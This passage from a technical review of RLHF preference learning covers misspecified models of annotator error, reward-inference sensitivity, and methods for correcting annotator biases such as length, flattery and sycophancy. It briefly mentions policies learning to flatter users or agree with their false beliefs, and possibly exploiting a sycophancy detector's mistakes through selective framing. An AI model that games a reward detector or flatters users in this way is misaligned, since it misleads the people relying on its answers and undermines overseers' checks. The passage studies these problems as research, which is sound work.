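Another approach is to collect data besides choices, such as response times. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The choices carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

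Response times could help to tell a close comparison from one where the annotator paid little attention. They may not reveal a hidden flaw, because someone who never notices a security hole may take just as long as someone facing a real tie. They are also unlikely to expose a default, because an annotator who likes lists can choose one quickly whether the liking is a mistake or a value. In the same experiment, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, but people may also look longer at the option they are already about to choose.

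Evidence about how a person reached a decision can distinguish between explanations that fit her actions equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which estimate she used, provided the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean, but we can't read an annotator's reasoning this way.

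Separating a mistake from a value is much easier if the developer can ask the annotator. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities directly and using those to interpret their comparisons, though they leave the details to future work. A developer could also show an annotator what she missed and see whether she changes her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems still apply, because people's statements about their own mistakes are also behaviour, and they note that such judgments can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. The developer has to assume that the annotator's second, better-informed answer is closer to what she wants than her first. That assumption is already part of the definition of an intended preference, and it is much weaker than assuming that her first answer was right.

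## How accurate must an assumed model of human error be?

Developers can't learn values from choices without assuming something about how people err, and no such assumption will be exactly right. They therefore need to know how wrong the assumption can be before the learned reward becomes misleading. Most research on this question is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches a demonstrator act in a simulated task and infers which rewards would explain her actions. A demonstrator chooses among many actions that affect the rest of the task, whereas an annotator usually picks one of two finished outputs, so only some of the results apply to comparisons.

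### A tiny mismatch with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the error in a model of human behavior as the KL divergence between how a person acts and how the learner assumes she acts. They proved that, however small a divergence is allowed, some possible person stays within that limit in every situation and still leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The theorem covers only data in which she always takes her most likely action, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

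In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She values high numbers if her reward parameter θ is close to 1 and low numbers if it is close to 0. The learner sees her pick 1 and concludes that θ is close to 1. Her θ is actually close to 0, but a quirk makes her a billion times more likely to pick a number within a tiny distance of 1 than her values alone would make her. That interval is so narrow that the quirk hardly changes her overall behaviour, but the learner's only observation falls inside it. They think such a case is unlikely in practice because the person's errors must fall exactly where the data do.

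The proof confines a quirk in behavior to a narrow interval within a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't carry over to comparisons, which have only two options. If the assumed win rate is nearly right for every pair, the inferred reward gap is too, except where one output almost always wins. (Win rates of 99% and 99.9% imply gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.) A model that is right only on average is less safe, because annotators could badly misjudge a few pairs, such as programs with hidden security holes, without changing the average much.

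### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̂ the inferred one, then under a condition on the models

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true behaviour} \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour})\big]$$

The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The fit then has a single peak.

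With unlimited data, the bound follows from two facts. Moving from the best-fitting reward to the true one worsens the fit by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. This move can't worsen the fit by more than the KL divergence, because no prediction fits the data better than the person's actual choice probabilities.

Log-concavity fails when an action makes sense for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for those in between. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6. The parameter of someone who moves up could be in either range, and a slight change in the assumed model could switch the inference from one range to the other.

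The Bradley–Terry model meets the condition as long as no output wins almost every time. Its curvature for a single reward gap is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win rate, so c is at least 0.09 if win rates stay between 10% and 90%. In the first section's example, A is better by 0.5, but annotators who favour length choose it only 38% of the time. A model that assumes no bias would predict 62% at the true gap. The divergence between these two rates is 0.12, so with c = 0.09 the fitted gap can be wrong by at most 1.65. It is wrong by 1.0, which is within the bound but large enough to put B ahead of A.

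Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make this objection in general terms. Doubling a reward moves it far from the original without changing any ranking. A very small reward and its negative are close together but rank everything in opposite orders. The bound guarantees that A stays ahead of B here only if the assumed win rate is within about 7 percentage points of the real one.

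Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in simulation. Demonstrators crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal worth 3, avoiding lava and passing a nearer stopping place worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of not going as intended. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance, and others undervalued later rewards. The learner assumed they did neither and chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. In all three grid layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner inferred the landing pad's position from 10,000 observed moves.

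The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate the pooled play and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then started with an assumed model of near-perfect play and mixed in a growing share of the imitation. As that share grew, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is an easy test because each step brings the assumed model closer to the truth, whereas a developer who replaces one theory of human error with another may get no closer.

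### Harmless and harmful mismatches

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which mismatches between the assumed model and actual behavior do no harm. If the learner assumes noisy rationality, a wrong value of β is the only mismatch that leaves the inferred ranking of all strategies intact. If the learner only needs to identify the best strategy, many more mismatches are harmless, because it is enough that people take the best action most often and every other action sometimes. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any mismatch.

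The result about β carries over to comparisons if β is the same for every pair. The more generous result does not fully carry over, because it requires an assumed model that can reproduce whatever people do. Noisy rationality can reproduce the behavior of any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes, but the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce cyclic choices, and its closest fit to them may rank the wrong output first, as in Xing's example.

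Their 2024 paper adds that a learner can go badly wrong by slightly misjudging how much people discount later rewards. For example, a traveller might be able to reach her destination directly or by way of a stopover. Adding 990 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next step won't change her behaviour if she values a reward at 0.99 of what it would be worth one step earlier, because the changes cancel. At 0.98, they make the stopover route worth 10 points more, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. So two sets of rewards that explain her behaviour equally well at one discount rate can favour different routes at another.

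Hong and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a small error in the discount rate causes only a limited mismatch in behaviour. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, and their tests had one unknown number, while Skalse and Abate allow every conceivable reward, including ones with offsetting amounts of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards might remove the problem. Neither result matters much for annotators who compare finished answers, since there are no later steps to discount.

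### What a known bias can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated tasks, with 64 possible rewards in each. When the learner knew how the person erred, seven of the eight kinds had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than rational behaviour did. The exception involved distorted perceptions of gains and losses.

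Their clearest example is a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed, so watching her reveals almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake by leaving the road if she cares a lot about speed, and merges if she cares less. The researchers used four possible sets of preferences, so there were 1.39 units of information to learn. The learner gained 0.70 units from a driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.56 from one who planned five, and 0.004 from one who planned seven.

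This also applies to pairwise comparisons, because one of the proofs concerns a choice between two actions. An annotator who never errs picks A over B whether A is better by 0.5 or by 2. A noisy annotator with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so a developer who knows β can infer the size of the gap from how often she picks A.

A wrong model of human error can distort inferences about values more than the errors do. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume noisy rationality in people who had other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she never considered a larger one further away, and the learner concluded that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one. A learner that assumed the right kind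 of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed only noise.

### Learning the errors from data

A developer could try to learn how people err instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, then used it to infer what they wanted. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids and had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. One version learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. Another had no known rewards and started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly.

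The table shows the reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred goals. Each figure is an average over six simulated people, one of whom had no systematic bias.

| How the learner modelled people | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
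| Learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed perfect rationality, with exact planning instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

For people without noise, learning their biases was no better on average than assuming they had none. The learned models were useful mainly because they did well with both groups, whereas each fixed assumption failed with one. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for people without noise, where exact planning earned 96%. For noisy people, exact planning didn't help a learner that assumed perfect rationality. An exact planner that assumed noisy rationality might have done well, but they didn't test one.

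The version with no known rewards earned only 2.6% on average when it did not start from the assumption that people plan well, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. For pairwise comparisons, the equivalent of known rewards would be a set of pairs with known answers.

### Options that people never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

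Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the options a robot assumed she had, with 24 trials of each. The median loss was zero for every kind, but one kind had an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 and about zero for the two most similar kinds, and its worst trial lost 24.7. In these trials, the robot's list of her options wrongly included the best option and omitted some that she really had. Her choice could then be the worst option on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted.

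A developer can be wrong about which options an annotator compared, even when both outputs were on the screen. An annotator who reads only the opening of each answer is in effect choosing between two openings. If the better answer has the worse opening, she will pick the other, however large the true gap in quality. The developer will then wrongly record her choice as a judgment of the two full answers.

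### Does the annotator judge the result or the decision?

The studies so far concern errors in how people pursue a goal. With comparisons, a developer can also be wrong about what the annotator is judging. Suppose she watches two short clips of an agent at work. The usual assumption is that she adds up the reward collected in each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed instead that she judges the quality of the agent's decisions, which they call the regret model. Both have the form

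$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\Big[\sum_{\text{clip 1}} \gamma^t x_t \;-\; \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \gamma^t x_t\Big]\Big)$$

where γ is the discount rate and x is what she counts at each step. Under the usual assumption, x is the reward. Under the regret model, x is the value of the agent's move minus the value of the best move available, assuming perfect play afterwards. A perfect move scores zero and a mistake scores less.

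*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators don't necessarily expect the agent to play perfectly. In its model, an annotator values a move according to how well she believes the agent will act afterwards. The paper illustrates this with an agent that can take a safe path worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a win or a loss. The table assumes that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, that β = 1, and that both clips end before the outcome.

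| What the annotator judges | Gap in favour of the risky move | She chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected in the clip | 0 | 50% |
| The decision, if the agent will go on to win | 1.0 | 73% |
| The decision, if she expects the agent to lose 70% of the time | −0.4 | 40% |

The annotator's values are the same in every row. A developer who reads the 40% as a judgment about rewards would conclude that she dislikes the risky move, when she only doubts that the agent can finish the job.

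Dandekar and colleagues tested how annotators' wrong beliefs about an agent's random moves affect training. They trained agents on simulated comparisons in a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and a cliff. Each agent moved at random a fixed share of the time, and the simulated annotators assumed a share that could be wrong. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 when the annotators knew this and 1.71 when they assumed 30% random moves. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.36 with accurate beliefs and −8.45 when annotators assumed no random moves. But a larger mistake wasn't always worse. The agent that never moved at random earned more when annotators assumed 50% random moves (3.47) than when they assumed 30%.

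They then tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs. Some participants first watched a self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The control group didn't differ significantly from either group.

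The evidence is suggestive at best. The final analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, from 138 of the 259 participants. The crash video may also have made people value caution more, rather than changing what they expected of the car.

The distinction matters when annotators judge part of a longer task, such as the first few steps of a coding agent's work. It makes no difference when they compare two finished answers to the same prompt. Nothing happens after either answer, and the value of the best available answer is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison.

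### When a mismatch reverses a ranking

For comparisons of finished outputs, a wrong β is the mildest mismatch because it only rescales the estimated value gaps between outputs. Uneven attention can reverse a ranking, but differences in attention as modest as those found in the Arena votes would rarely do so.

A bias towards an attribute is more dangerous, because it shifts gaps instead of stretching them. If the true bias towards long outputs is 1.0 and the developer assumes 0.8, every estimated gap between a long output and a short one is off by 0.2. This reverses the ranking only when the short output is better by less than 0.2. Suppose the true gaps between long and short outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ignoring the bias would then reverse 34% of these pairs, while assuming 0.8 would reverse 8%. This fits what Chan and colleagues found, that a rough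 estimate of the right bias is much better than none.

No such limit applies when annotators never see what makes an output better, or when they judge an unfinished task by what they expect to happen next. Their error can then be as large as the value of what they missed or wrongly expected.

Training also increases the accuracy a developer needs. Assuming a bias of 0.8 leaves an error of only 0.2, but at an optimisation strength of τ = 4, that error more than doubles the odds of a long answer.

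## Does correcting for a named bias recover the intended preference?

A developer who decides that response length shouldn't count can try to remove its influence from the reward. Usually, the developer names the attribute, estimates how strongly it sways annotators' choices, and excludes that effect from the reward used to train the policy. Some methods do this while fitting the reward model to the choices, and others add training data or adjust the finished reward.

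A correction can remove an attribute's influence without recovering the intended preference. The influence is gone once the attribute no longer raises or lowers an output's score. Recovering the preference requires scores that match what annotators would have chosen without the error. If length is sometimes a sign of a better answer, a reward that ignores length introduces a new error.

### Removing too much

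Suppose being longer adds 0.6 to an output's log-odds of winning, where 0.2 reflects completeness, which annotators want, and 0.4 is error. A developer who removes the full 0.6 undervalues complete answers by 0.2. The table compares a long answer with a short one, and the first column shows how much better the short one is in other respects.

| Short answer's other advantages | Annotators' choices favour | After removing 0.6 | Intended preference |
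|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Long, by 0.5 | Short, by 0.1 | Long, by 0.1 |
| 0.4 | Long, by 0.2 | Short, by 0.4 | Short, by 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Short, by 0.2 | Short, by 0.8 | Short, by 0.6 |

The full correction gives the right answer in the second row but the wrong one in the first. If the other advantages are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it reduces the share of such pairs in which the choices favour the wrong answer from 15% to 8%. If 0.4 of the 0.6 were real, it would instead raise that share from 7% to 16%.

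Subtracting the bias of exactly 0.4 would leave no error for training to enlarge. But comparisons alone can't separate a shared bias from a value, so the choices reveal only the total of 0.6.

### Controlling for style on a leaderboard

The simplest correction gives the attribute its own term in the Bradley–Terry fit. Chatbot Arena's operators did this for style in their ranking of language models, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. With a single attribute, the log-odds that model A beats model B become

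$$r_A - r_B + w z, \qquad z \propto \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the total length means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. The fit estimates the models' scores and the weight w together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by their scores alone. These scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

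LMSYS controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249. With that weight, a one-unit difference in length on the rescaled measure turns an even contest into a 56% win rate. Lists had a weight of 0.031, but this rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the fit, presumably because long answers contain more lists. A developer who corrected only for formatting would therefore have attributed part of the effect of length to formatting.

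The ranking changed noticeably, with GPT-4o mini falling from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini falling from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th. Whether the new order is closer to what voters intended is uncertain, because the correction is based on observed votes rather than an experiment. A model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better. The correction then attributes some of that quality to length, so the model gets too little credit. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and hoped to run randomised trials. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. Arena similarly warns that positive answers may also be better.

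Modeling a bias as a separate term corrects for it only if the developer removes that term from the final score. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra inputs, including length and whether the output refused the request. This raised the models' scores for predicting choices in HH-RLHF from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a reward model that predicts choices better can also reproduce the annotators' mistakes more closely.

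### A bias parameter for each annotator

BA-DPO, the method of Ferrara and colleagues, applies the same idea while training a policy. In ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), the policy's own probabilities imply a reward, equal to log(π/π₀)/τ up to a constant, and training widens the gap u between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs. BA-DPO adds the annotator's bias to this gap before predicting her choice, so the loss for one comparison is

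$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \theta_k(\delta_{\text{chosen}} - \delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

with θₖ for annotator k's bias and δ marking the attribute, as before.

The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each comparison. Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1.0 towards long answers and the policy doesn't yet favour either answer. The comparison gets a weight of 0.27 if she chooses the long answer, because her bias already explains much of that choice, and 0.73 if she chooses the short one. A comparison between answers of similar length keeps the ordinary weight of 0.5. Training estimates the biases along with the policy, and the developer then keeps only the policy.

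The policy has no information about who cast each vote, so only the annotators' average bias affects it. Fitting one bias parameter for all annotators produced nearly the same policy as fitting a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. The individual deviations still helped predict each annotator's votes.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on biases they had planted. They took 7,177 pairs of answers and signed many of them with first names that suggest a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, with an average bias of about 1.0 towards women's names and a similar bias towards names common among Black Americans. The table shows the probability that a small model (half a billion parameters) signs its answers with each kind of name.

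| Training | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BA-DPO, both attributes named | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| BA-DPO, only gender named | 0.84 | 0.99 |

DPO turned a moderate bias into a near-certainty, as expected from the analysis of amplification. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift, depending on the attribute and which of two models was trained, without lowering an automated judge's score for the answers.

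Some bias remained partly because the annotators disagreed. A third of them tended to vote against answers with Black-coded names, which cancelled out some of the other votes. The average bias was 1.13, but when two answers differed only in the ethnicity of the name, the log-odds were just 0.70. BA-DPO estimates the bias from the votes, so its estimate was too low, and the rest of the bias stayed in the policy.

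In this experiment, removing the names' influence recovers what the annotators were supposed to judge, because a signature doesn't make an answer better. The votes also came from the formula that BA-DPO assumes. The result is a useful check that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real annotators would be a harder test.

The last row of the table shows what happens when a developer misses one of two biases. The preference for Black-coded names remained in full, as expected, but BA-DPO also removed only 28% of the preference for women's names. The policy has to choose whole names, so when training pushed it towards Black-coded names, it settled mainly on those of Black women, which raised the share of women's names. This result comes from a single training run, but the same thing could happen whenever an unnamed attribute tends to occur with the named one.

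A developer can choose the right frequency directly for some attributes. Ferrara and colleagues took the policy that DPO had biased, varied the names in its own answers, and trained it further with a fixed offset and no new votes. After they calibrated the offset, the two probabilities fell from 0.96 and 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.47. They point out that length has no such fair value.

### Real annotators and long answers

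To study length bias, Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset that records who made each comparison. Excluding ties, it has 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators. They called an answer long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its rival, and annotators chose the long answer 73% of the time. DPO increased the small model's average answer length from 289 tokens to 385, while BA-DPO increased it to between 335 and 341. With an 8-billion-parameter model, BA-DPO again prevented about half of the increase.

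Removing half of the lengthening could be too much or too little, since nobody knows how much of these annotators' preference for length was a mistake. So the researchers checked how well each policy's implied reward predicted votes held out of training. The small DPO policy was 13 percentage points more accurate when one answer was long than when the two were similar in length, which suggests that it had learned to favour length. BA-DPO reduced the difference to 2 points or less. An older method, R-DPO, subtracts a fixed amount for each extra token. It removed 77% of the lengthening, but the difference became −4 points, which the researchers interpret as a new bias towards short answers.

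A difference of zero is good evidence that the policy no longer reflects the annotators' preference for long answers, but poor evidence that it retains their intended preference. In a similar set of runs, the DPO policy correctly predicted 64% of votes when one answer was long, but only 52% when the answers were similar in length, little better than chance. After BA-DPO, the figures were 53% and 52%. This small model had apparently learned mostly that the annotators liked long answers, and little else remained after the correction. A policy that had learned their intended preference would still favour long answers where the extra detail helps.

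### Training on rewritten answers

A developer can instead add comparisons in which the attribute loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for reward models, using the same five attributes they had tested in people's choices. To make the test pairs, they had rewritten each answer twice, first to add the attribute and then to remove it, so that clumsy wording was less likely to favour one version.

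People were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the attribute (a correlation of −0.12), but reward models tended to score that version higher on the same pairs (+0.36). The models' rankings differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs.

To correct the models, the researchers took existing comparisons in which neither output had the attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected output. They then paired the original winner with the altered loser. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new comparisons for each attribute, plus 250 ordinary examples for lists and for jargon.

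Unlike the test pairs, these training pairs differ in more than the attribute, because the winner was already the better answer. The label is fairly safe because adding padding to the worse answer is unlikely to make it better than the winner. But the attribute appears only in the losing answers, so a reward model can learn that lists are bad, when the developer wanted it to learn that they don't matter.

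The middle column shows how much less often the reward models chose the version with more of the attribute. The last column shows how much their disagreement with people changed, with 95% intervals. All figures are in percentage points.

| Attribute | Choosing the version with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
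| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The influence of all five attributes fell, though the drops for lists and flattery could be due to chance. The models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

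Before correction, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so correcting for these biases moved the models away from people's choices. The correction for length was too small, and the models still chose the longer version about 45% of the time, compared with 34% for people.

The human judgments are a reasonable stand-in for intended preferences because participants had to justify their choices in writing. The large improvement for vagueness deserves more caution. Judging those pairs required specialist knowledge, so the three judges were the researchers themselves, who already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

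### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

A penalty leaves the reward model as it is and takes something off the score of any output with the attribute. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs. Let m be the average weight, e^(τr), of the starting model's answers of each kind. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

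$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

The resulting policy agrees no more often than the starting model did. Among policies that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would have produced.

In the earlier example, where every agreeing answer scored 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5 at any τ. At τ = 4, it brings the rate of agreement from 76% back to 30%. In the example where one agreeing answer in a hundred scored very high, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. No penalty is needed at τ = 1, because training already makes agreement rarer, but at τ = 4 the formula gives a penalty of 0.85.

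This goal is modest because the corrected policy still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, as the starting model did, whereas someone who wanted accurate answers would presumably want a rate close to zero. The penalty also requires a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. They prove that their penalty is optimal but don't test it.

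Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a simpler penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They then scaled the probe's score to vary about three quarters as much as the reward, and subtracted it from the reward.

To test it, they had a language model write up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems and used the reward to pick the best one. Some prompts said the user liked the poem, and others said the user disliked it. With the original reward, choosing from more candidates made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely, but with the penalty, the feedback followed it less.

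Feedback on the same poem shouldn't become kinder just because the user likes it, so this influence is worth removing. The experiment didn't measure whether the feedback became more accurate or useful. The researchers left the trade-off between control and performance for later work.

### When one shortcut replaces another

A correction can also strengthen a bias that the developer didn't name. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right.

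Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes. Lamparth and colleagues think that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. This fits the earlier finding that reward models give lower scores to correct answers that begin with an expression of doubt. Some of the accuracy loss may simply be due to shorter responses leaving out reasoning that would have led the model to the right answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

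Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar effect with R-DPO. At its published strength, R-DPO's length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

For example, suppose the reward adds 1 for each standard deviation of length and 1 for each standard deviation of confidence, and the developer removes the length term. If both attributes are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, training at τ = 1 raises average confidence by the following amounts, in standard deviations.

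| Correlation between length and confidence in the starting model | Rise in confidence, before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (long answers hedge more) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 (long answers hedge less) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, rewarding length indirectly encouraged hedging, which held confidence down. Removing that reward makes confidence rise twice as much. The same correction to the same reward does not cause this harm in the second row, and it reduces overconfidence in the third.

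Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of outputs, which would give the same result in all three rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score that depends only on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes too much, even if the score accounts for each output's true quality. A correction's outcome also depends on what the starting model tends to write.

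One study found that a published method for adjusting rewards for length overcorrected in the newest reward models tested. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. However, a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same general request, all four of the newest models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

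They also retested the method of Fein and colleagues, which uses linear probes to subtract named biases from a reward model. Fein and colleagues had found that their length probe worked as intended on an older reward model with a strong length bias. In the retest, correcting the rewards improved the selected answers for four of five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. Twelve reported better results from the policy but did not check a stated list of other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different starting models, then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

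Even these checks cover only the attributes that someone thought to measure. They also require a measure of quality that doesn't share the annotators' mistakes. Correct answers provide one for trivia questions and mathematics problems, but to assess tone, a developer would need better judgments from people.

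## Can unreliable comparisons be detected and given less weight?

Correcting for specific biases removes only the ones the developer thought to name. A developer could instead estimate how reliable each comparison is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. This requires a way to recognise unreliable comparisons, but not a list of suspect attributes.

### Lowering β for suspect choices

Horter and colleagues give this job to a language model, the detector. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the fallacy in the Linda problem. Each comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

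$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used θ = 0.40 and k = 30, so an estimated D of 0.30 gives a β of 0.95, and 0.50 gives 0.05. Training the reward model minimises −log σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)), so a comparison with β near zero has almost no effect on the model.

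The estimate of β depends on both the question and the annotator's answer. Someone with statistical training may say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller. That answer keeps a high β even though the question misleads most people.

The tests used simulated annotators instead of people. One dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions with known answers, covering eight biases. The other, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. It has no such answer key, so Horter and colleagues counted the least biased option, according to its bias metric, as correct and the most biased option as the mistake. The simulated annotators made three biased choices for every sound one. Horter and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of CogBias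 test questions that the trained model answered correctly.

| Sound to biased choices | Fixed β (1.0) | β adjusted for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The untrained model scored 42.4%. When biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one, training with a fixed β made the model almost always wrong. Adjusting β prevented this. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% after training. Training the Mistral model this way didn't significantly change its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

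These figures are less impressive given that each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The 53.5% at five to one is barely better than that. On BRU, the adjusted model scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β. Its score was 8.3 points above the untrained model's, but with only 21 test questions the difference could be due to chance.

### How different must the weights be?

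A single repeated pair shows what the detector has to achieve. Suppose annotators choose the sound answer n_s times, with rationality parameter β_s, and the biased answer n_b times, with β_b. If g is the reward gap in favour of the sound answer, the total loss is

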